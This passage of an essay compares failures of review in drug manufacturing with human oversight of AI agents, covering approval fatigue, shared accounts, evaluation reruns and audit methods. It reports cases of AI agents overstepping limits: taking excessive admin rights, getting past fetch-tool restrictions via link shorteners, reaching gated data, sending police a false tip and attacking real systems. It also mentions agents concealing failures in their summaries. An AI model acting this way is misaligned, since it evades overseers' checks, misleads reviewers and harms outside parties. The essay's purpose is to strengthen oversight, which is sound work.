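The missing process validation is more instructive, because careful reading of the documents might not have revealed it. Every procedure an agent writes can be accurate while the set lacks one that the law requires. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to know the requirements from another source, such as the regulations or experience. Asking the same agent whether anything is missing is a poor substitute. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought that nobody at Purolea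 knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. She did not read the letter as an objection to drafting documents with AI.

The letter also can't show how common the problem is. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, and the first to discuss its use in quality systems in detail, according to Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted there. A letter that mentions AI can also concern a different problem, such as a company selling an AI-based medical device without permission. FDA says the company itself told investigators about the AI. A procedure written by AI looks much like any other, so a company that didn't disclose its use of AI might never be counted.

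### The European drafts of July 2025

European regulators started writing rules on AI before the Purolea inspection. On July 7, 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, the international network of inspectorates, opened a three-month consultation on a new Annex 22 on AI, a revised Annex 11 on computerised systems and a revised Chapter 4 on documentation (PIC/S, 2025). According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the three texts with PIC/S.

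Annex 22 is not final. EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and was being revised. In June, EMA (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. Pharmaceutical Online's newsletter *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called it a draft on November 17. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that by April the regulators had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 but still had about 2,900 on Annex 11 to review in detail.

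PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. This rules out generative AI, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Companies could use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

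It isn't clear whether Europe would count writing Purolea's documents as a critical use of AI. A specification determines which batches are fit for sale, so writing one looks critical, and Europe would then forbid what FDA allows with a review. But a European inspector might reason that a draft has no direct effect on a product until a qualified person approves it.

PIC/S wants the models it does allow to be tested thoroughly before use. The company must set the pass mark in advance, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It must keep the test data away from the people who train the model, and record when and how many times it uses the data. It must also investigate and justify any failure and any test data it leaves out. These rules guard against the kind of repeated testing that got Barr into trouble.

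### When the draft requires checks on the reviewer

Two clauses deal with a human-in-the-loop, a person who makes a decision based partly on a model's output. If the company has tested the model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, the "consistent performance of the operator should be monitored like any other manual process". The company must also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model".

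Suppose a camera system inspects 10,000 glass vials, of which 100 are cracked. It catches 90 and passes the other ten. The manufacturer considers ten missed vials too many, but instead of improving the model, it has an operator look at the pictures of all the vials the system passed.

| Cracked vials the operator notices, out of the ten | Cracked vials that reach patients | Share of all cracked vials caught |
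|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 8 | 92% |
| 0 | 10 | 90% |

The operator signs the same form in all three cases. Only about one picture in a thousand shows a crack, so an operator who has seen hundreds of good vials in a row may well stop looking closely. The company can check for this by mixing in 50 pictures of vials it knows are cracked. An operator who catches 45 of them is clearly looking more closely than one who catches ten.

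Both clauses apply only where the company has reduced its testing of the model. If it tests the model fully and adds a reviewer anyway, the annex does not require it to monitor that reviewer. This is defensible, because the model has met the standard without a reviewer. But managers, and perhaps inspectors, will probably count the reviewer as an extra safeguard without knowing whether the reviewer catches any errors.

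PIC/S points out that a company replacing people entirely with a model must know how well the old process performed before it can set the model's pass mark. The annex would therefore require a manufacturer to measure how well its human inspectors perform just before it stops relying on them.

### Signatures, logs and accountability

The other two drafts cover records of human decisions, whether or not AI is involved. Under PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a company remains accountable for records that AI produces. Anyone who signs a record must be qualified and authorized for the task, and the signature must show whether they wrote, reviewed or approved it. At a company like Purolea, this would at least require someone to state in writing that they had reviewed the AI-written procedures.

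Under Chapter 4, records made at the time of a decision should also include what influenced it. If a reviewer accepted a result because a model had rated it normal, the record should presumably include the rating. An investigator could then look for reviewers who never disagree with the model, although careful reviewers would also agree with a very good model.

PIC/S's *Annex 11* would turn much of what inspectors learned from shared logins and unread audit trails into rules. It requires personal accounts, as FDA does, and bars anyone who does manufacturing or laboratory work from holding administrator rights, which FDA only recommends. People not directly involved in the work must review its audit trail, which would have disqualified Able's supervisors, who replaced failing results themselves. Reviewers must normally do this before the company releases the batch, and should concentrate on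 signs of trouble such as repeated activities.

To sign electronically, a user has to log in again, and the system adds the date and time. For further signatures made immediately afterward, a password or fingerprint is enough. These signatures provide good evidence of who signed and when, but very little evidence of whether they read what they signed.

### Is a duty to review enough?

FDA's approach to Purolea implies that the existing duty is enough if companies carry it out. Hubmayr defends this position in *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, arguing that FDA applied its existing standard to AI and did not create a new one. Waldstein likewise told NutraIngredients that companies should verify documents whether a person or an AI wrote them.

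Having one rule for all documents has advantages. A company cannot escape it by disputing how much of a text the AI wrote, and inspectors do not have to identify the author. It also makes clear who is accountable. Purolea got into trouble because it ignored the rule, and a stricter one would probably not have worked any better there.

Able is the better test of a duty to review, because its quality unit did approve batches and the review still didn't work. AI could make this kind of failure more common by producing documents faster than people can read them. Suppose a quality unit receives ten new procedures a month and spends two hours reviewing each. If its colleagues start using AI and send it fifty a month, the same 20 hours allow 24 minutes per procedure, though all fifty will still be signed.

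Hubmayr gives another reason for doubt when he describes automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to examine output less closely when it looks complete and authoritative. If he is right, reviewers with the same duty will check a polished AI draft less closely than a colleague's untidy one. Purolea is a poor example of this, because nobody there seems to have reviewed the output at all. Hubmayr recommends training reviewers to stay sceptical, but a company that only trains them will not know whether the training worked.

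The objections to testing reviewers are mostly practical. Experienced people can disagree about whether a procedure is adequate, so a test of document review may not have clear right answers, as a test for spotting cracked vials does. Reviewers who suspect a test may also concentrate harder than usual, and a small company may have nobody independent to write one. Waldstein suggests a simpler check, that staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of a document. For example, an inspector could ask the signer why a limit is 95 percent and not 90. A good answer shows that the signer understood that document, but not that they read the others they signed.

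These difficulties do not justify exempting reviewers from testing. The draft of Annex 11 already calls for companies to evaluate staff training in computer security, for example with simulated tests. A company could test document reviewers in much the same way, by removing a required procedure from a practice set and seeing whether the reviewer notices. Such tests are most needed where a company uses human review as a reason to test the AI less, as PIC/S recognised in Annex 22.

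The final version may make that situation more common. Paris reports that many commenters on the draft opposed a ban on particular technologies and wanted rules based on risk. EMA responded with a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. In the event's announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how much human oversight companies still need once they have technical guardrails, and whether that oversight is sufficient. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

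Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, doubts that the ban will survive but thinks it hardly matters, because language models would struggle to meet the annex's other requirements. One is proof that the test data were not used in training, and a drug maker cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. That objection seems too strong, since PIC/S lets companies collect their test data after training has finished. His other objections are harder to answer. A language model's explanation of its output may not reflect how it produced that output, and its confidence score is not the probability that a statement is true.

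If EMA relaxes those requirements to allow language models, human reviewers will have to make up for the missing tests. The draft's two clauses on monitoring reviewers and recording their work would then apply to far more people, if EMA keeps those clauses in the revision.

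## Which of these failures recur when people oversee AI systems

Drug regulators are still deciding how people should review the work of AI, but software developers already do it many times an hour. Many of them use AI agents that write code and run commands on their computers, and some of these agents stop to ask for permission before a risky step. The developer is then in much the same position as the second person in a drug laboratory, who has to judge somebody else's work from a record and sign.

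The failures in drug factories are likely to recur wherever the same causes are present. Direct evidence that they have recurred in AI oversight is much stronger for some failures than for others.

### Approving without reading

At Able Laboratories, reviewers signed files that gave them little basis for objecting. Reviewers elsewhere had too many records, or too little training to understand them. They could approve a batch in a few seconds, whereas rejecting it caused trouble for everybody.

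A developer supervising an agent works under the same conditions. Approval requests keep coming, nearly all of them are harmless, and the developer wants the job finished. The person who approves an agent's commands is also usually the one who asked it to do the work, whereas drug rules put the quality unit in a separate department from production.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how such a reviewer gets worse over time, a problem they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Approval fatigue sets in when reviewers face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias leads them to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also lose the skill to judge the work because the agent now does it for them. Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation in 1983 that the more a machine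 does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that reviews other people's research, so it explains why the failure is likely but does not measure it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured how often users approve requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking to approve leads people to stop paying close attention. Users approved 93 percent of the requests, according to company figures quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent.

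A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they can be critical. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she wanted something different.

To find out whether reviewers notice danger, somebody has to put some in front of them. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks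 risky ones. It gives the totals and the number of disagreements, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

These results are discouraging for anyone planning to back up an automated check with a human reviewer. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Commands that get past the software apparently tend to look harmless to people too. Adding the testers' review would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

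The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would naturally explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of people in each group or explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see a dangerous command. Fatigue can account for only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

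Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing at stake, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But real developers review requests for months rather than for one session, which might make them less careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That could be reasonable, because someone who sees three important requests a day may do far better than someone who sees fifty routine ones, but the study did not test this.

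The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may use the two modes for different kinds of work and because an AI model graded the sessions.

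Reviewers can also struggle when they get a lot of work at once. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI had graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops focused more on how people experienced the task than on how many errors they caught, so they show only that reviewers can tell when a task is too much for them.

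Some evidence points the other way. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki on AI, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that the share of sessions in which users let Claude Code approve everything automatically rose from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among experienced ones. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have stopped reading every request and started watching for trouble instead. That can be sensible, but it prevents a bad deletion only if the user notices in time. The interruption rate also doesn't include harmful actions that users missed.

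The evidence for loss of skill is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite early results such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these don't show that experienced engineers can no longer judge a command. They also cite developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A busy expert might take these shortcuts without having lost any skill.

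Rubber-stamp review is still the best documented of the four failures, but it is less clear whether it counts as control decay. Decay requires a check that used to work, and the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Permission requests that stop one dangerous command in seven come close to creating that illusion.

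### Agents that act under a person's name

Laboratories often shared logins for convenience, which let some analysts delete results without leaving a name.

Convenience has the same effect with agents. The quickest way to give an agent access to email, files and databases is to let it use an account that already has access, usually the employee's own. The log will then record that J. Smith deleted a folder at 14:02, but not whether she did it herself, the agent did it on her instructions, or the agent did it without instructions.

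The confusion is worse in a company that requires two people to agree to a change. Suppose an agent on Smith's account writes new code, and a copy of the same agent on Jones's account approves it. The log shows two names, although no person has read the code. An inspector would have more trouble noticing this than noticing that everybody in a laboratory logged in as "LAB".

Agents can also end up with more rights than their work requires, as the analysts at Interpharm Praha did. Anthropic reports that when someone there asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and stopped Claude.

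Standards bodies and software companies recognize this problem. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, argues that an agent should carry proof of its own identity and of the person it is acting for, rather than act as if it were the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends to websites so that a site can check that they came from the agent. Huawei's cloud business warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the computer with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the machine.

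These warnings and remedies do not establish how many companies let agents use a person's account, let alone how often someone has exploited the confusion to hide a mistake. The causes are clearly present, so it is reasonable to expect this failure, but nobody has documented it in the detail that FDA gives in a warning letter.

Shared logins should be easier to fix with AI agents than they were in laboratories. A computer can issue a separate credential to each agent in a fraction of a second, without the 40-second delay of switching users. But a company also has to be able to trace each agent's identity back to the person who started the work, which is difficult because many agents exist for only a few minutes and some start other agents.

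### Signing too late and signing in advance

People at drug plants could backdate records because they wrote the date themselves, and they had a reason to do it if admitting a gap meant more work than hiding it.

Backdating is unlikely when an AI agent has to request permission to run a command. The agent waits for the developer's approval and the software records the time, so the developer cannot backdate the approval without altering the log.

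Larger decisions are more exposed to backdating. A company may require a manager to sign a risk assessment before it releases a model or gives an agent access to customer records, and the assessment may be an ordinary document that someone dates by hand. If the agent starts work on Monday and the manager finds the unsigned form on Thursday, possibly after a deadline has passed, the manager has the same choice as an analyst with an empty signature box. Some managers will probably write Monday's date. There is little published evidence that anyone has done so, but such cases would rarely come to light without inspectors to compare the dates with other records.

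Signing in advance is different, because AI companies offer it as a feature. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, for example, which in practice lets it do almost anything. About 62 percent of users had at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or switched approval requests off entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

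A standing rule resembles the blank maintenance forms at Tentamus that somebody had already signed, since in both cases a person approves something without knowing what it will be. The rule is less misleading, because the log can show that a rule approved the command, whereas a completed Tentamus form would have looked like a record of work the signer had done. The log becomes misleading only if it describes every such command as "approved by the user".

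Rules also stay in force after the circumstances they were written for have changed. A developer who allows all Python programs in March, for a project with nothing to steal, may still have the rule in October, when the same computer holds customer data. Controls could plausibly decay this way without any dishonesty. Anthropic's auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring the broadest rules, but they apply again once the user switches to another mode.

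### Repeating an evaluation and reporting the best score

An analyst can hide a failure by retesting if results vary between runs, the test is easy to repeat, and someone sees the result before deciding whether to report it. AI evaluations often meet all three conditions. A model may answer the same question differently each time, rerunning the test takes little effort, and the developer often does the testing, so it can see the results before deciding which to report.

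The clearest case is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by scores calculated from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

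Choosing the best of ten versions isn't cheating in itself, since a drug company may try ten recipes for a tablet and sell the best one. Part of a higher score may also reflect a better model. The researchers therefore also submitted several versions of their own to the real site, and found that a company can gain an advantage even if the versions are identical. That part of the gain is luck, like the one pass from five tests of a bad batch. Choosing the best result breaks the scoring method's assumption that the published results are an unbiased sample.

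The site's policy permitted all this, much as Ava's written procedure permitted trial injections that nobody reported. But the site had not disclosed the policy, so readers of the ranking could not tell how many attempts were behind a score.

Researchers have observed selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popularity. Rerunning a safety test until the model passes would matter more. The conditions are the same, and the commercial pressure could be greater because a failed safety test may delay a release, while a mediocre ranking does not. It is therefore reasonable to expect developers to do this, though the Chatbot Arena case does not show that any have.

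Developers can also adjust a safeguard until it passes a test they know well. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, guarded against this when it tried to get synthetic attacks past auto mode. It showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks, let the company strengthen the check, and then retested it with a second set that Anthropic never saw. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because Anthropic could not have tuned the check to the second set.

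When the reviewer is software, the agent can do the retesting itself. If auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. The alternative is often safer, which is what the user wants, but each new attempt also gives a dangerous command another chance to get through. If the check misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one of three dangerous commands gets through. The true figure is probably lower, because a check that blocks one command tends to block similar ones.

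Claude Code falls back to asking a person after being blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Anthropic set that limit in advance, as the judge in the Barr case required for retests. The weakness is that the decision then goes to a user who may habitually approve almost everything, although three blocks in a row should make any user pay closer attention.

Claude sometimes tries to get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which the model used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it found a way to reach data that required a token or a fee.

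### Faster than the reviewer, and often the author of the record

Finished tablets wait in a warehouse until the quality unit releases them. If the reviewers fall behind, the company loses money, but patients do not receive unchecked tablets. Many of an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, take effect immediately, with no holding period for review.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among its concerns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If an agent takes an action every five seconds and a careful check takes thirty, an hour of the agent's work takes six hours to check, and an hour of work by ten such agents takes sixty.

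Much of the work was still slow enough to follow at the start of 2026. jc-aiwiki gives a median of about 45 seconds for each turn by Claude Code, so a developer could often check the result before continuing. But the longest turns, the top 0.1 percent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and a reviewer who comes back after a turn that long is inspecting actions already taken.

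The reviewer may also depend on the agent for an account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. Reviewers in drug plants had a similar problem, because the notebooks they read were written by the analysts whose work they were checking. At Able, the instrument software kept a separate record. The software that runs an AI model can likewise log every command, whatever the model writes in its summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary makes the same mistake as Able's quality unit.

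The comparison is weaker for how evasive habits spread. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as evidence of success, training may favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, because tired people approve those quickly. They do not claim to have observed this. Laboratory analysts can also learn what their reviewers skip, but a habit trained into a model reaches all its users instead of staying in one laboratory.

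Laboratories also have more potential informants than a company that gives the same work to copies of one AI model, because people who have to falsify results may become angry or ashamed and call the regulator. An employee exposed the fraud at Able, and a former employee exposed Ranbaxy's.

### Review without an inspectorate

No inspectorate has the powers over AI developers that FDA has over drug factories. Outside review of AI companies depends largely on their cooperation.

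In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's assessment of its own models for the AI evaluator METR, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Anthropic seems to have behaved well, but a drug inspector who could read only the factory's own summary would probably have passed Able.

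Without inspectors, the public mostly learns of an incident when the company finds it and decides to disclose it, which can take a long time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting through the tip form. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

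The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The cause was a gap in the model's instructions, which banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage from the company's report in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

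This is a case of late detection rather than control decay. None of these accounts describes someone who was assigned to check the model's submissions and stopped doing so. The rules had a gap from the beginning. The delay is also short by the standards of the drug industry, where Able's failing results sat in its database for years. Anthropic published the case itself and says that the cases of this kind it has found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check whether there were others.

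### Logs that keep everything

Drug inspectors have to work with whatever records a laboratory kept, but AI developers can store every word a model writes and every command it runs, and search all of it later.

Anthropic needed to do this in the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed them in August while assembling files to share with METR. A drug company may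 discover problems in much the same way while preparing for an inspection.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each of the 9.2 million.

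No drug inspector has had such a complete record, but the search has familiar weaknesses. The reviewer saw only what the first scan passed on, as with any filtered audit trail. The reviewer was also Claude, checking the work of other Claude models, so it could miss errors that they share. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

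Developers can also replay a model's decision. An inspector who finds an old, unreported failure cannot have the analyst retest the same solution, because it has been thrown away. Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then observed what the model did next. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic also concluded from the transcripts that the models had never tried to hide evidence of their actions.

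A company can rerun a model repeatedly from the same point, but it can't reproduce the human review, because the person who clicked "approve" now knows how the decision turned out.

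## Using inspectors' methods on human oversight of AI

Nobody can rerun a human review, so a company that wants to know whether its reviewers pay attention has to collect evidence while they work. Drug inspectors pieced this kind of evidence together from gate logs, backups and rubbish bags. A company that runs AI agents can decide in advance what to record, and much of what it needs already passes through its own computers.

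Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person stops or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs over days or weeks and then changes the system or the way people work with it. Inspectors' methods are a form of systemic oversight. The person applying them should not be the reviewer being tested or a manager who is waiting for the agent to finish.

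### Eight tests and the records they need

| Method in drug plants | Test of AI oversight | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each analyst | Can the company trace every approval to one person? | Individual reviewer accounts, and separate credentials for agents |
| Tracing every signal to a report | Does every agent run that needed a review have one? | The computer's own list of runs and actions |
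| Comparing records that different people keep | Did the approval come before the action, and was the reviewer at work? | System logs that reviewers and agents cannot edit |
| Checking whether a workload is feasible | Could anyone have read the request in the time it was open? | Opening and decision times, and the length and difficulty of each request |
| Counting every injection | How many times did the developer run a safety test before reporting a result? | A numbered list of all evaluation runs, including aborted ones |
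| Unannounced inspections | Do the reviews look the same on a day nobody prepared for? | Logs that an auditor can open without notice |
| Rotating investigators | Does a new reviewer reject work that the old one passed? | A history of who reviewed which agent, and when |
| Confidential reporting | Do reviewers believe in the check they perform? | Reports that bypass the reviewers' managers, with what the company did about each |

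An auditor can test the accounts by telling an agent, in a safe copy of the system, to approve its own request. The system should refuse. If the agent can approve the request under an employee's name, a signature in the real log does not show that a person made the decision.

To match runs to reviews, the company must first decide which actions need a review, since an agent that opens a thousand files a day doesn't need approval for each one. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve every payment and deletion. The auditor lists the payments from the bank's records and the deletions from the database's, then looks for the approval of each one. If a standing rule allowed an action, the log should name the rule and the person who wrote it.

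For safety evaluations, the computer should number each run when it starts, before anyone has seen a score. A developer could still run the test elsewhere, so the auditor also needs the bill for computing time, much as FDA compares the ingredients a storeroom issued with the batches a company reports. If one full run takes 40 hours of computing and the bill shows 560 hours, the developer paid for enough time for 14 runs. If the safety report describes only 3, the auditor asks about the other 11. Some may have crashed or been software tests, which is harmless if the developer recorded the reason at the time.

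Unannounced inspections are much easier here than in the drug industry, where inspectors may need a visa to visit a foreign plant. An auditor with direct access to the logs can open any day's approvals without telling anyone. An auditor who has to request files should specify which day's records to send and expect them within the hour, since a company with a week's warning could create records of reviews that never happened.

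Rotation needs more care. Familiarity seemed to make investigators of device plants miss more, and a reviewer may likewise come to trust an agent she sees every day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for a different reason, to protect reviewers' attention. Rotation also lets a company compare one reviewer's decisions with another's. If one reviewer approved all of an agent's work for three months and her replacement rejects 3 percent of it in the first week, somebody should re-examine those rejections to see which reviewer was wrong. But a newcomer knows the work less well and may miss errors that an experienced reviewer would catch. A company can avoid some of this loss by keeping its reviewers in place and sending one request in twenty, chosen at random, to a second person who does not see the first decision.

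Reviewers may know that a check has become a formality long before anybody examines the logs, but they need a safe way to report it and someone who will act. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reporting channel would not have helped if the people receiving the reports had ignored them too, so the auditor needs the list of what happened to each report. The list should also go to someone outside management, such as a board committee.

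### An invented approval log

Suppose an insurance company lets AI agents correct customer records and pay refunds, and an employee must approve each change before the agent makes it. The four entries in this log are invented. The approval tool recorded the opening and approval times, and a separate database server recorded when each change took effect.

| Run | What the agent asked to do | Request opened | Approved | Took effect |
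|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | Correct one postcode | 10:02:07 | 10:02:11 | 10:02:12 |
| 4102 | Run a 900-line script that merges duplicate customers | 10:02:12 | 10:02:17 | 10:02:18 |
| 4103 | Refund $40 | 10:02:19 | 10:02:25 | 10:01:50 |
| 4104 | Delete 212 inactive accounts | none | none | 10:03:02 |

A reviewer can compare two postcodes in four seconds but cannot read 900 lines of code in five, because that would take 15 minutes even at one second a line. The reviewer may have read the code the day before, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion.

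The refund took effect 35 seconds before the approval. A wrong clock is unlikely to explain this, because the two machines' clocks agreed to within a second on the runs just before it. Either the agent can pay refunds without waiting for approval, or the approval tool lets people sign after the refund is paid. The deletion has no approval, and an auditor who read only the approval tool's records would not have learned of it.

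Suppose also that the same reviewer approved 500 requests in two weeks and rejected none. Her manager would need to know how many of those requests were faulty before taking this as a sign of a reliable agent and a smooth process.

If 2 percent of the requests are faulty and an attentive reviewer catches half of the faulty ones, she should reject about one request in a hundred. The chance that she rejects none is:

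(1 − 0.02 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The clean record is itself a warning, because an attentive reviewer would hardly ever produce one. The warning fades as the agent gets more reliable:

| Share of requests that are faulty | Faulty requests expected in 500 | Chance that an attentive reviewer rejects none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 5 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 78% |

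At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, most attentive reviewers would have a clean record too. Suppose the manager already believed that one reviewer in ten approves everything without reading. The clean record should raise her suspicion of this reviewer from 10 percent to about 94 percent if the fault rate is 2 percent, but only to about 12 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

The calculation is rough. It assumes that attentive reviewers never reject a sound request. Real ones sometimes do, which makes a record with no rejections a little more suspicious. The calculation also treats the faults as independent. If a single bad instruction caused all ten, a reviewer who misjudged the first would probably misjudge the rest, and a record with no rejections would be less surprising. Even if faults were common, an honest reviewer could read every word and reject nothing if the requests, like the printouts at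 Able, did not show what was wrong.

The company could try to find the true fault rate by having experts recheck approved requests. If the rate were 0.1 percent, they would have to recheck about 3,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault, assuming they recognised any fault they saw.

### Planting known faults

A quicker test is to add known faults, such as 20 faulty requests added to the reviewer's next 500. A reviewer who approves everything will catch none, while one who catches half of such faults would miss all 20 only about once in a million tests. Because the tester knows how many faults were added, the test works however rare real faults are and doesn't require guessing how reliable the agent is.

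Twenty faults are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't reading, but too few to rank those who are reading. A reviewer who catches ten of the twenty could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, so bonuses based on these scores would mostly reward luck.

The design of the faults matters at least as much as the number:

- Approving a planted request must have no effect. Anthropic's vendor met this condition in its experiment with dangerous commands.
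- The faults should resemble ones that have got through before, such as a refund to the wrong customer or a script that deletes more than its description admits. If every planted fault is an obvious attempt to erase the whole database, a good score shows very little.
- Some planted requests should look alarming and be harmless. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce errors of its own, and that at its best it means overruling a system when it is wrong and relying on it when it is right.
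- Someone outside the reviewers' department should write down the list of faults in advance and lock it. Nobody can then drop the ones that reviewers missed, as a laboratory might drop a failed test.
- The permanent log should mark planted requests once the test is over, so that a later investigator does not mistake them for real ones.

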